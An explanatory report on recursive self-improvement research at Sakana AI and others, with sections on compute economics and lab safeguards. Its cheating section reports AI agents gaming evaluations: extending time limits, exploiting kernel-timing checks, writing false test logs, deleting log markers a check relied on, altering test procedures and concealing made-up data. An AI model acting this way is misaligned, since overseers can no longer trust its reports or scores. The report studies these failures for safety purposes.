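*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, a procedure the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. Jenny Zhang, who also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, did the research at Meta with colleagues from several universities.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as grading a solution. The meta agent reads the code and earlier results, then rewrites any part of the program, including itself. Both are very simple at the start, and the task agent calls a language model only once.

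The researchers had the system both predict whether a conference had accepted a paper and write reward functions in the same run. Reward functions score a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training. During the search the robot had to walk, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests over five runs of 100 rounds each.

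| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the original meta agent making every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent got 0 on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the large gain came from learning the correct format. Hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by people was not statistically significant, but they reached that level without manual adaptation. They also beat the 0.630 scored by the reviewer from the second version of The AI Scientist. On the small set of Polyglot coding tasks, however, hyperagents rose from 14% to 34%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 38%,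 so an editable procedure brought no clear benefit where people had already designed a suitable one.

Some changes to the meta agent were useful for almost any task. It built a tool for comparing scores across rounds and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that it should combine the two.

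To find out whether this was a general skill, Zhang and colleagues moved the hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They used a measure called improvement@k:

imp@k = score of the best of k new agents − score of the starting agent

The meta agent is held fixed, so the measure captures how well it improves other agents. With k at 50, the original meta agent scored 0.0 and the transferred hyperagents scored 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so the skill was in the meta agent, the part that makes improvements. The same test on the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave 0.0, so what its agents had learned did not carry over to the new task.

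This is the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving, but it compares only the original meta agent with one from a later round, so it can't show whether the gains are steady or shrinking. The longer runs suggest that transfer gives hyperagents a head start more than it accelerates their improvement. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could also change, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds, so the next 150 added only 0.010. Zhang and colleagues argue that progress naturally gets harder at high scores. That is true, but it also means this test can't show acceleration, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish it. Wen reached the same conclusion about the whole field in September 2026, while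 accepting that some systems had improved how they produce later updates in limited settings.

People still set the tasks, the language model, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Dream-RSI, by contrast, replays past discoveries to improve the policy that guides exploration, but leaves the coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

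Other researchers have adopted the two-part design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design optimization algorithms that contain neural networks. One agent edits the algorithm's code, and the other edits both the first agent's instructions and its own.

### The loop at the largest labs

Google DeepMind has an advantage over Sakana AI because Google owns the models that its search system, AlphaEvolve, uses. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to schedule computing jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It had also cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 1%.

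That completes a loop, since the next Gemini can run the next AlphaEvolve, but the loop is weak. Faster training doesn't by itself make Gemini a better programmer, and Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said each turn of the loop takes months. If every generation cut training time by another 1%, ten generations would save less than 10%.

In June 2026, Sakana AI wrote that attempts at recursive self-improvement with leading models were happening almost exclusively "inside the world's two largest compute clusters".

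### What should count as recursive self-improvement?

Sakana AI has a reasonable case for calling its work an early form of recursive self-improvement. Its researchers had a language model invent a training method in 2024, and a year later their agents were rewriting their own code. Restricting the term to a finished loop would make it useless for describing progress toward one. Some academic definitions are also broad. Ren and colleagues formally define self-improvement as a system obtaining and keeping updates to its own model or scaffold, and they count memory as part of the scaffold, so even ALE-Agent's notes qualify under their definition.

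But that definition covers self-improvement, and "recursive" also implies something about the next round of improvement. The same survey applies a stricter standard to early systems such as Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which got better with practice. It describes them as advanced learners because their learning methods never changed. Schmidhuber's own definition requires a system to improve how it learns, and then how it makes those improvements.

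It is probably most useful to call a system recursive only when an experiment shows that its earlier changes helped it make later ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this standard for coding, and hyperagents meet it more convincingly because their skill at making improvements carried over to a new task. Tang's loop has the right design but needs more rounds. LLM-Squared, ShinkaEvolve and The AI Scientist are better described as automated research tools that could become parts of such a loop. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* goes too far in saying that the system can "continuously self-improve", since its longest reported searches lasted 80 rounds. The company's four-phase plan is more careful and places recursive self-improvement in the third phase, after automated research.

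## Can self-improvement make up for having less computing power?

In the last phase of Sakana AI's four-phase plan, countries build advanced AI with modest computing power. Sakana's systems have done useful research on small budgets when the experiments were cheap. But they rely heavily on models trained by richer companies, and they haven't shown that a small budget is enough to build a leading model. More generally, economists have tried to estimate how far research effort can replace computing power, but the best-known attempt produced two opposite answers.

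### The argument from scarcity

Sakana AI argues that scarcity leads to efficient methods. It points to Japan, which became a leading manufacturer without abundant natural resources by redesigning the factory floor and continuously improving it, and to human intelligence, which evolved under tight constraints. The company wants advances that accumulate on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets", meaning far less computing power than the largest cloud companies have.

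The factory comparison is reasonable, since shortages can lead people to better methods. The comparison with evolution is weaker. A human brain runs on very little energy, but evolving it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. The brain is evidence that an efficient design exists, but not that one can be found with little computing power.

Companies with plenty of compute also have reason to save it. One that spends billions on training gains far more from a 1% saving than a small lab does, and Google has already used AlphaEvolve to find such savings.

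### How much compute does Japan have?

Sakana AI hasn't disclosed how much compute the lab can use, but some of the company's sources of compute are public. In 2024 it was one of seven institutions to win several months' use of a supercomputer through GENIAC, a government programme for developers of generative AI. In *We received a supercomputing grant from the Japanese government*, the company still placed itself on the "GPU Poor" side (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). It later chose a cloud service from GMO Internet, which uses Nvidia's H200 chips and ranked 37th among the world's supercomputers in November 2024. Ha said the service's ready-made software let his researchers start work without spending time on setup.

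The economy ministry, METI, has run GENIAC since February 2024, and the programme is now in its fourth cycle, with 16 projects. It aims to make Japan less dependent on foreign AI infrastructure, according to the OECD's *GENIAC* (2026). METI has also approved up to 72.5 billion yen in subsidies for five cloud projects, the OECD reported. Up to 50.1 billion of that is for Sakura Internet, and up to 1.93 billion is for the group that owns Sakana AI's supplier, GMO Internet.

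*Japan AI Infrastructure*, a December 2025 overview by the supplier Introl, lists the supercomputer ABCI 3.0 at 6.2 exaflops, or 6.2 billion billion calculations per second. It also lists more than 10,000 GPUs at SoftBank and an expansion to 10,800 at Sakura Internet. These figures describe computing power across Japan, and Sakana AI can use only what it rents or wins in grants.

The largest companies have far more GPUs. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year. SoftBank and Sakura together have about 6% of that number, although some of their GPUs are newer and faster than the H100.

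### Few attempts can still cost a lot

A search that needs few attempts can still be expensive if each attempt costs a lot. ShinkaEvolve's 150 attempts at circle packing were cheap because a computer can check a packing almost instantly. The Darwin Gödel Machine made only 80 new agents, but a run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, or $275 per agent. TTT-Discover, which retrains its model during the search, tried 25,600 programs for about $500, or 2 cents each.

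This table lists the resources that some of Sakana AI's projects reportedly used. For The Agentic Scientist, the figure is the number of attempts multiplied by the hardware and time allowed for each one. An H100-hour is one hour on one H100 chip.

| Project | Attempts | Cost or upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | 80 agents | About $22,000 over two weeks |
| ALE-Agent in Contest 058 | 4,773 calls to language models | About $1,300 over four hours |
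| ShinkaEvolve on the maze solver | 320 programs | About $60 |
| The Agentic Scientist on the mathematics model | 50 cycles | 250 H100-hours, plus model fees |
| The Agentic Scientist on the optimizer for robots | 30 ideas | 1,440 H100-hours, plus model fees |

A university department could supply even the largest of these budgets. The 70 projects that The Agentic Scientist carried out without human steering could use at most about 8,100 H100-hours in total. SoftBank's 10,000 GPUs provide that many chip-hours in under an hour.

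Most of the cost of running the Darwin Gödel Machine was for testing. Zhang and colleagues reported that a test on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while one on 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost $5. They pointed out that companies with leading coding agents also spend a lot on full-time engineers to design them. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) later estimated that a run on SWE-bench with newer Claude models cost about $13,000, again mostly for testing.

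The high cost also weakens the evidence for self-improvement. One run each of the full Darwin Gödel Machine and the two main ablations, one without self-improvement and one without an archive, cost about $42,000 in total. Running each three times would have cost about $126,000, which may explain why each was run only once on SWE-bench.

The full system also cost more than the version in which the original agent wrote every edit ($22,000 versus $10,000). Both ran for 80 rounds, but better agents tend to use the language model more, and more of them qualify for the longer tests. The full system's 11-point lead therefore measures the benefit per round, not per dollar. With $22,000, the cheaper version could have run for more than twice as many rounds, though its progress had already slowed, so it might not have caught up.

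A search that uses little compute can also lead to a test that uses much more. When ShinkaEvolve looked for a better load-balancing loss, it trained 30 small models, and the researchers then tested the winning loss on a single larger one. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size times the number of tokens, so this test used more than twice as much compute as the whole search. Without it, the researchers would not have known whether the new loss helped larger models.

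### Did ALE-Agent win by using more compute?

The claim that ALE-Agent won "not by burning more inference" is hard to reconcile with Sakana AI's statement in the same announcement that the win came partly from "massive inference-time scaling", meaning heavy use of language models while working on a problem.

Perhaps the company meant that the agent's lessons made each call more useful, but Sakana AI still paid for a lot of calls. About $1,000 of the $1,300 went to language model fees, or roughly 21 cents per call. In its report on the contest, Sakana AI named "moving away from purely heavy LLM call reliance" as a goal for future versions, so it evidently thought the agent still relied heavily on these calls.

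The $1,300 spent running ALE-Agent in a programming contest is very little for a company but quite a lot for an individual entrant. ALE-Agent is a good example of a cheap system, but it used a lot of inference to win.

### Models that other companies trained

These costs exclude training the models Sakana AI used. Sakana AI paid a fee for each call, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had paid for the huge training runs and spread that cost over many customers. Sakana AI has acknowledged that improvements in the underlying models made The AI Scientist possible.

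A better rented model sometimes improves an agent as much as a long search does. Switching to a newer Claude model raised the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent by 9.5 points, with no further search. Anthropic supplied the compute behind that gain, although the gain also depended on the scaffold that the search had built.

Renting a model is a sensible way to do research because it lets a lab spend its own compute on experiments. The lab can also choose among suppliers, and The Agentic Scientist's results with Kimi K3 suggest that a cheaper model can be good enough.

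But relying on other companies' models is an awkward basis for national independence. A supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse to serve a country, and it may keep its strongest models for its own researchers. Sakana AI also has close ties to Google, which invested an undisclosed sum in it as part of a partnership, as reported in eWEEK's *Google Invests in Sakana AI to Strengthen Gemini’s Reach in Japan* (2026). The planned Sakana Sawara model would reduce the dependence on suppliers, but Sakana AI would have to pay for training it.

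### What if the largest labs use the same methods?

Sakana AI publishes much of its work. Lange and colleagues released ShinkaEvolve under a licence that lets anyone use it, including companies with a thousand times as much compute. The Agentic Scientist is also open source.

Suppose a small lab has enough computing power to run 100 experiments a month and a large one has enough to run 10,000. A new method halves the computing power each experiment needs, so the small lab can now run 200. If the large lab also adopts the method, it can run 20,000, which is still a hundred times as many.

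More experiments don't always produce proportionally better results. The Agentic Scientist did no better with four workers than with two, though both ran the same total number of cycles. If the extra 19,800 experiments mostly repeat what the first 200 found, the small lab may do nearly as well. This is more likely for a narrow problem with a known best answer than for training the strongest general model, where companies have kept finding uses for more compute.

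A country may also not need to catch up. If a hospital network needs a model that reads Japanese medical records accurately, halving the cost of making one is valuable even if Google uses the same method. Sakana AI has this in mind when it writes that nations could build "the AI systems their own problems demand". In the same passage, it also promises to change the geography of frontier AI, but the frontier moves whenever the leaders improve. Efficient open methods make the first goal much more likely, but to achieve the second, a small lab would need methods that large labs can't copy or that work better at small scale.

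### Research effort and compute in an equation

Economists ask a more general question about how much faster AI research would go if AI systems greatly increased the amount of thinking that goes into it, but the compute for experiments stayed the same.

A common way to calculate this is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal shares for the two inputs, it is

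output = (½ · Cʳ + ½ · Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

C is the compute available for experiments and L is the research effort by people and AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can replace experiments, for instance by ruling out bad ideas in advance. If it is below 1, good ideas pile up while they wait for a free chip. (At exactly 1, economists use a different formula.)

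Start with C and L both at 1, so output is also 1, then raise research effort tenfold and leave compute alone. With σ at 0.5, r is −1:

output = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

With σ at 2, r is ½:

output = (0.5 + 0.5 · √10)² = 4.3

The difference grows as research effort increases:

| Research effort, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 30 |
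| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Under the same formula, if σ is 2, a lab with a tenth of a rival's compute can match the rival's output with about 2.8 times as much research effort, which a good automated researcher might well supply. If σ is 0.5, the lab can't exceed a fifth of the rival's output, even with unlimited research effort.

### What the data could not decide

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and estimates of compute from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and employees are easy to substitute for each other.

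On this reading, σ was 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 28% more compute per employee. If so, research effort could make up for a lot of missing compute.

But the models also grew, and an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to full size:

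near-frontier experiments = x · research compute / compute used to train leading models

If a company's research compute grows tenfold but its leading models also take ten times as much compute to train, it can only run as many of these experiments as before. The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of full size predict the full-size result well enough, x is 1,000.

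This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra research effort achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu didn't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should have left the estimate of σ unchanged, and it changed completely. The second relies on a rough assumption that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training, a ratio taken from one report of OpenAI's spending in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warned that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

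The data also come from four leading labs, from a period before AI did much of their research. A small lab that improves small models may face quite different limits. Whitfill and Wu found the same split in every variation they tried, so reanalyzing the same 27 observations is unlikely to settle the question. An experiment could help more. A lab could give one automated researcher different amounts of compute, give different researchers the same amount, and measure how much each change improves the models they produce.

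The second version suggests that Sakana AI's approach could help most if its AI became better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. This would raise x, so the lab could learn more from the same chips. A more efficient training method doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because it makes the small tests and the leading model more efficient by the same proportion. Neither ShinkaEvolve nor The Agentic Scientist has yet shown that it can improve predictions from small tests.

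### Could progress accelerate on fixed compute?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated whether AI research could keep speeding up if compute and the number of human researchers stayed the same. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress helps research by increasing capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks.

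AI can't make up for having less compute just by becoming more efficient or just by learning to do every task. A more efficient AI still has to wait for people to do the tasks it can't. An AI that can do every task but is no more efficient has to spread the same compute over more work.

Tadepalli estimated a return for each of the two. The return for efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, because each improvement then speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

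| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them and was the largest source of uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of how quickly efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten.

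This is encouraging for a lab that specialises in efficiency. But Tadepalli counted only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Including it could make acceleration less likely, perhaps much less likely if σ is close to 0.

The condition for acceleration doesn't depend on how much compute a lab has, so in principle a small lab could meet it. But more compute means faster progress at every stage. If two labs start from the same point with the same methods, the one with more compute pulls ahead, and its lead grows as both accelerate.

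## How have these systems cheated, and what safeguards does the lab promise?

Automated research saves compute only if its results are real. At least four of Sakana AI's systems have raised a score or got around a limit in ways their designers did not intend. The developers found and reported three of these cases, and outsiders found the fourth. When Sakana AI announced the RSI Lab in June 2026, it promised "verifiable safeguards from the start" but didn't say what they would be.

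### Why a search finds the flaws in its test

No evaluator measures quality perfectly, so

score = real quality + error

A search that keeps the highest scores favours good programs, but it also favours programs whose error happens to be large. Suppose the evaluator has a flaw that one program in 500 exploits by accident. The chance that a search comes across the flaw at least once is

1 − (499/500)ⁿ

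where n is the number of programs it tries. That is 2% for 10 programs, 26% for 150 and 86% for 1,000. A person who tries ten programs will probably never notice the flaw, but a long search will probably find it. If exploiting it raises the score more than honest improvements do, the cheating program wins. It also becomes a likely parent, and its descendants can inherit the trick.

A language model may find the flaw much sooner because it doesn't change programs at random. If it can see the evaluator's code, it can look for a weak point. Developers also often train models by rewarding them for solving coding tasks, and the US standards agency NIST has pointed out that this may teach them reward hacking. A lab that rents such a model may therefore get one that has already learned to do this.

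Other companies' models have done much the same. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program looked it up and returned it. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls such cheating a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly improve code, and warns that real performance can fall while the score rises.

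A search can also fit its test too closely without cheating. The optimizer that The Agentic Scientist designed for simulated robots includes a mechanism that can switch on only in the longer robot test, not in the short runs that train its networks. The search used that test to decide which programs to keep. Lange and colleagues saw the mechanism as a sign that the robot test had influenced the design.

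### Time limits, speedups and test logs

In the earliest and mildest case, in 2024, the first AI Scientist sometimes edited the code to extend the time limit when an experiment ran too long, instead of making the experiment faster. Lu and colleagues reported this in their own paper and recommended running the system in a sandbox. A year later, the Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access.

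The most embarrassing case came in February 2025, when Sakana AI introduced the AI CUDA Engineer. This system rewrote ordinary machine learning code as kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana AI reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation.

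Another report, Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, described a user who measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed to a subtle mistake in Sakana AI's code. He added that the company should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

Sakana AI admitted within days that the system had found a way around the checks in its evaluation code and could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's apology. Sakana AI said it had closed many of the loopholes by making the software that checks and times the kernels more robust, and that it was revising its paper.

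This kind of mistake is serious for a lab that wants AI to improve AI, because faster training code is one of the first things such a lab would look for, and a false speedup could end up in the software that trains the next model. A simple safeguard is to time a complete training run with the new kernel and compare the trained models, since a kernel that skips its calculation would probably ruin the training.

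The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the clearest example of cheating, because an agent broke an explicit instruction. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't. In this case, an agent wrote a false log of tests it had never run, and later took the log as proof that its code worked. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the agents edit their own code to reduce such false claims, and used a check to score how well they did.

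The agents found real ways to reduce the problem, but one of them defeated the check by removing the log markers it relied on, although the researchers had told the agent not to change them. The check then reported success. The researchers could trace the change because the archive records every agent's edits.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. This case fits that finding, since the agent only spoiled a score inside a sandbox. But they also warned that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-improvement could worsen the resulting faults with each generation. They suggested adding a component that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system, and that the agents cannot modify. The failed check shows why this would be useful, because it depended on code the agents could edit.

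### A changed test that the rubrics missed

The Agentic Scientist has many more checks than its predecessors, but in October 2026 Lange and colleagues reported that some of its programs had got past them. The task was to improve the training of a small mathematics model. In two of the three runs with Kimi K3 and the scaffold Pi, the agent also changed how the program tested the trained model. The original program had the model answer each problem once, but some of the new programs had it answer several times and took the most common answer.

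This raises the score without improving the training or the model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. If it answers each problem nine times and the majority decides, it will get about 73% right, even if all its wrong answers to a problem are the same.

Neither the evaluator nor the rubrics flagged these programs. The researchers found them in a manual review after the runs and excluded them from the results. In the same review, they also found altered tests in the experiment where two workers had no shared memory, so the problem was not limited to the Kimi runs.

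It is debatable whether this counts as cheating. The instructions called for a better training method but did not require the test to stay the same, and taking the most common answer is a respectable technique. A person given the same instructions might have tried it too, but would probably have disclosed it. Lange and colleagues blamed the specification, because none of the initial rubrics covered the test procedure either.

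Holding back some test problems would not have solved this, since voting also raises the score on new problems. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found something similar in *EvilGenie*, where they made it easy for coding agents to cheat, for instance by letting them edit the test files, and compared ways of detecting it. Held-out tests added very little. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, but changing the test is not clearly cheating when nobody has forbidden it.

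A more dependable solution is to prevent the agent from accessing the test. The agent's program could submit the trained model, and separate software could then ask the model each question once. Lange and colleagues want to turn rubric conditions into automated tests where possible, check those tests for reward hacking, and add independent scientific review.

### What a finished paper can hide

In all four cases, someone had to look beyond the reported score. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), published in the journal *PNAS* on 5 October 2026, examines whether the finished papers of AI research systems would reveal such problems. The study tested version 2 of The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory.

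The researchers invented a task so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether it was accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares. The systems had to develop a method for predicting which rows were accepted, test it and write a paper.

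In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so even a program that applied the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. Version 2 of The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, according to the run-by-run results in an earlier version of the study (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025).

The system did not look at the test answers during training. In these runs and one other, it used only part of the data or made up new data, and the papers did not always disclose this. According to Undark (2026), the systems sometimes seemed to invent a dataset and then write in the paper that they had used the original.

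Version 2 also tended to choose easy tests when it could see previous scores. It had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, with code names that gave no hint of their difficulty. When the list included the best known score for each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. In another experiment, it reported something other than the two specified measures of accuracy in 16 of 40 runs. The researchers saw this as unreliability because they found no clear sign that it was picking flattering measures.

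The most serious problem was how the system decides which experiment to develop or report. It is supposed to choose by the results on training and validation data and keep the test data for a final, independent check. Luo and colleagues gave it five finished experiments to choose from. Normally, the best one on training and validation data was also the best on the test data. They then reversed only the test results, so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test score. The table shows how many times the system picked each experiment in 200 trials with the normal test results and 200 with the reversed ones.

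| Rank on training and validation data | Times chosen normally | Times chosen with test results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 164 | 63 |
| Second | 16 | 2 |
| Third | 15 | 7 |
| Fourth | 5 | 30 |
| Worst | 0 | 98 |

The system's designers had let the language model that makes the choice see the test results, so it used them. This is much like p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. A system that can run hundreds of experiments can do this on a much larger scale, without anyone intending it.

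To test how easily these problems can be detected, Luo and colleagues had another language model audit a mix of sound and flawed projects. Some flaws had occurred naturally, and the researchers had added others. The auditor classified 53.7% of the projects correctly when it had only the paper, which is barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. The AI reviewer that scored The Agentic Scientist's 70 papers also reads only the text, so it probably has the same weakness.

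The study covers only two systems and one artificial task, and version 2 wrote its code with o3-mini because Anthropic had withdrawn the model it normally used. The auditor had instructions written for the flaws in the study, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones. Luo and colleagues did not test The Agentic Scientist, which keeps its final test data separate from the search and has an agent compare each paper with the data. Those changes address some of the problems they found, but only a similar outside test could show how well the changes work.

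A newer study suggests that such problems are still common. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reported on an assessment of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 84% of the papers, and none met all the criteria that scientists had set. Only three agents produced any papers that passed the integrity review.

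Cheating isn't inevitable, however. A team at Princeton built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.8 and gave it six days and $3,000 of computing for each of two research questions, taken from papers submitted to NeurIPS. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reported that the agent ran hundreds of experiments without reward hacking and noticed when it had made something up. But the researchers who wrote the original papers gave its work only 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because it settled on a hypothesis too early and judged its own work too leniently.

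### What the lab has promised

When Sakana AI announced the lab, it acknowledged that its systems had produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints. It called such failures "the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement" and promised to publish openly, including negative results.

In the paper on The Agentic Scientist, Lange and colleagues largely kept that second promise. They released the system's code and described the altered tests, although omitting them would have made the results look cleaner. They also reported disappointing results, such as the lack of benefit from extra workers. A single paper can't show whether the lab publishes all its failures, because outsiders don't know which experiments it hasn't published.

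Strangers could expose the false speedups quickly because Sakana AI had made its kernels public, and the company's accounts of later failures show other developers specific problems to guard against. But this openness helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone has time to look. The 70 projects that The Agentic Scientist carried out alone involved 1,400 research cycles, and reading every changed program by hand would take up much of the time automation is meant to save.

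The promise of "verifiable safeguards" is harder to judge because the announcement doesn't define them. The Agentic Scientist's checks on its claims and test data could qualify. An agent audits each draft using a read-only copy of the files, and the system watermarks its papers. Anyone can inspect the code for these checks, so they are verifiable in that sense.

However, these safeguards mainly protect the quality of research. They don't limit what a self-improving system may do or how capable it may become. The June announcement didn't mention a safety framework, which would set out the risks a developer tests for and how it will respond. It also didn't mention testing by outside organizations or capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer would add protections or stop.

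This gap is not very alarming for the systems published so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox and edited only the code around a frozen model, and its developers did not use the resulting agents on real software. The Agentic Scientist trained small models on narrow tasks. Sandboxes and human audits are reasonable protection for such experiments.

These safeguards would be less adequate in the third phase of Sakana AI's plan, when agents would write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent got past a check because it could edit what the check relied on, and agents that verify their own successors would have far more opportunities to do the same. Before starting that phase, the lab could publish which tests the agents cannot change, who outside the company will run them, and what result would make it stop.

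## Would proposals to slow self-improving AI reach a lab like this one?

Sakana AI's safeguards are voluntary, and outside rules currently add little to them. Most proposals to slow self-improving AI target the few companies, nearly all American, that train the most powerful models. Sakana AI works in Tokyo, trains small models and pays to use large ones. Under several laws, whether a developer faces the strictest duties depends on how much compute it uses for training, and Sakana AI plans to need as little compute as possible.

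### A warning the day before the launch

On 4 June 2026, the day before Sakana AI announced its lab, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a warning titled *When AI builds itself*. *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It mainly feared that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

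Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People still chose the goals, and Anthropic warned against reading these numbers as real-world training speedups.

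One of the examples was cheap enough for a small lab. Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and Sakana AI's plan has the same weak point.

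Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It said it would expect to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier also paused and everyone could verify it. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

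Such a deal wouldn't need Sakana AI, because the company isn't near the frontier. But Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Sakana AI hasn't shown that it is careless, though it does hope to help countries with little compute catch up.

Sakana AI's launch announcement doesn't mention Anthropic or a pause, and neither the company nor David Ha appears to have replied publicly to the warning or the later proposals. In September, when the heads of several American companies were calling for a slowdown, Sakana AI still described recursive self-improvement as "a natural option".

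In its reply, the Internet Governance Project (2026) treated the warning as a revival of old fears and pointed out that US unemployment was only 4.3%. That figure is a fair answer to predictions of mass job losses, but it is little evidence of whether people could control a self-improving system. The Council on Foreign Relations made the opposite objection, that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

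### The employees' letter and Amodei's speed limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stressed that they wanted preparations for a slowdown, not an immediate one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they turned to the government because no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

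A copy of the signature list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures on the first day. All but 18 signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. An international effort could still include Japan, but the letter didn't define which developers it would cover.

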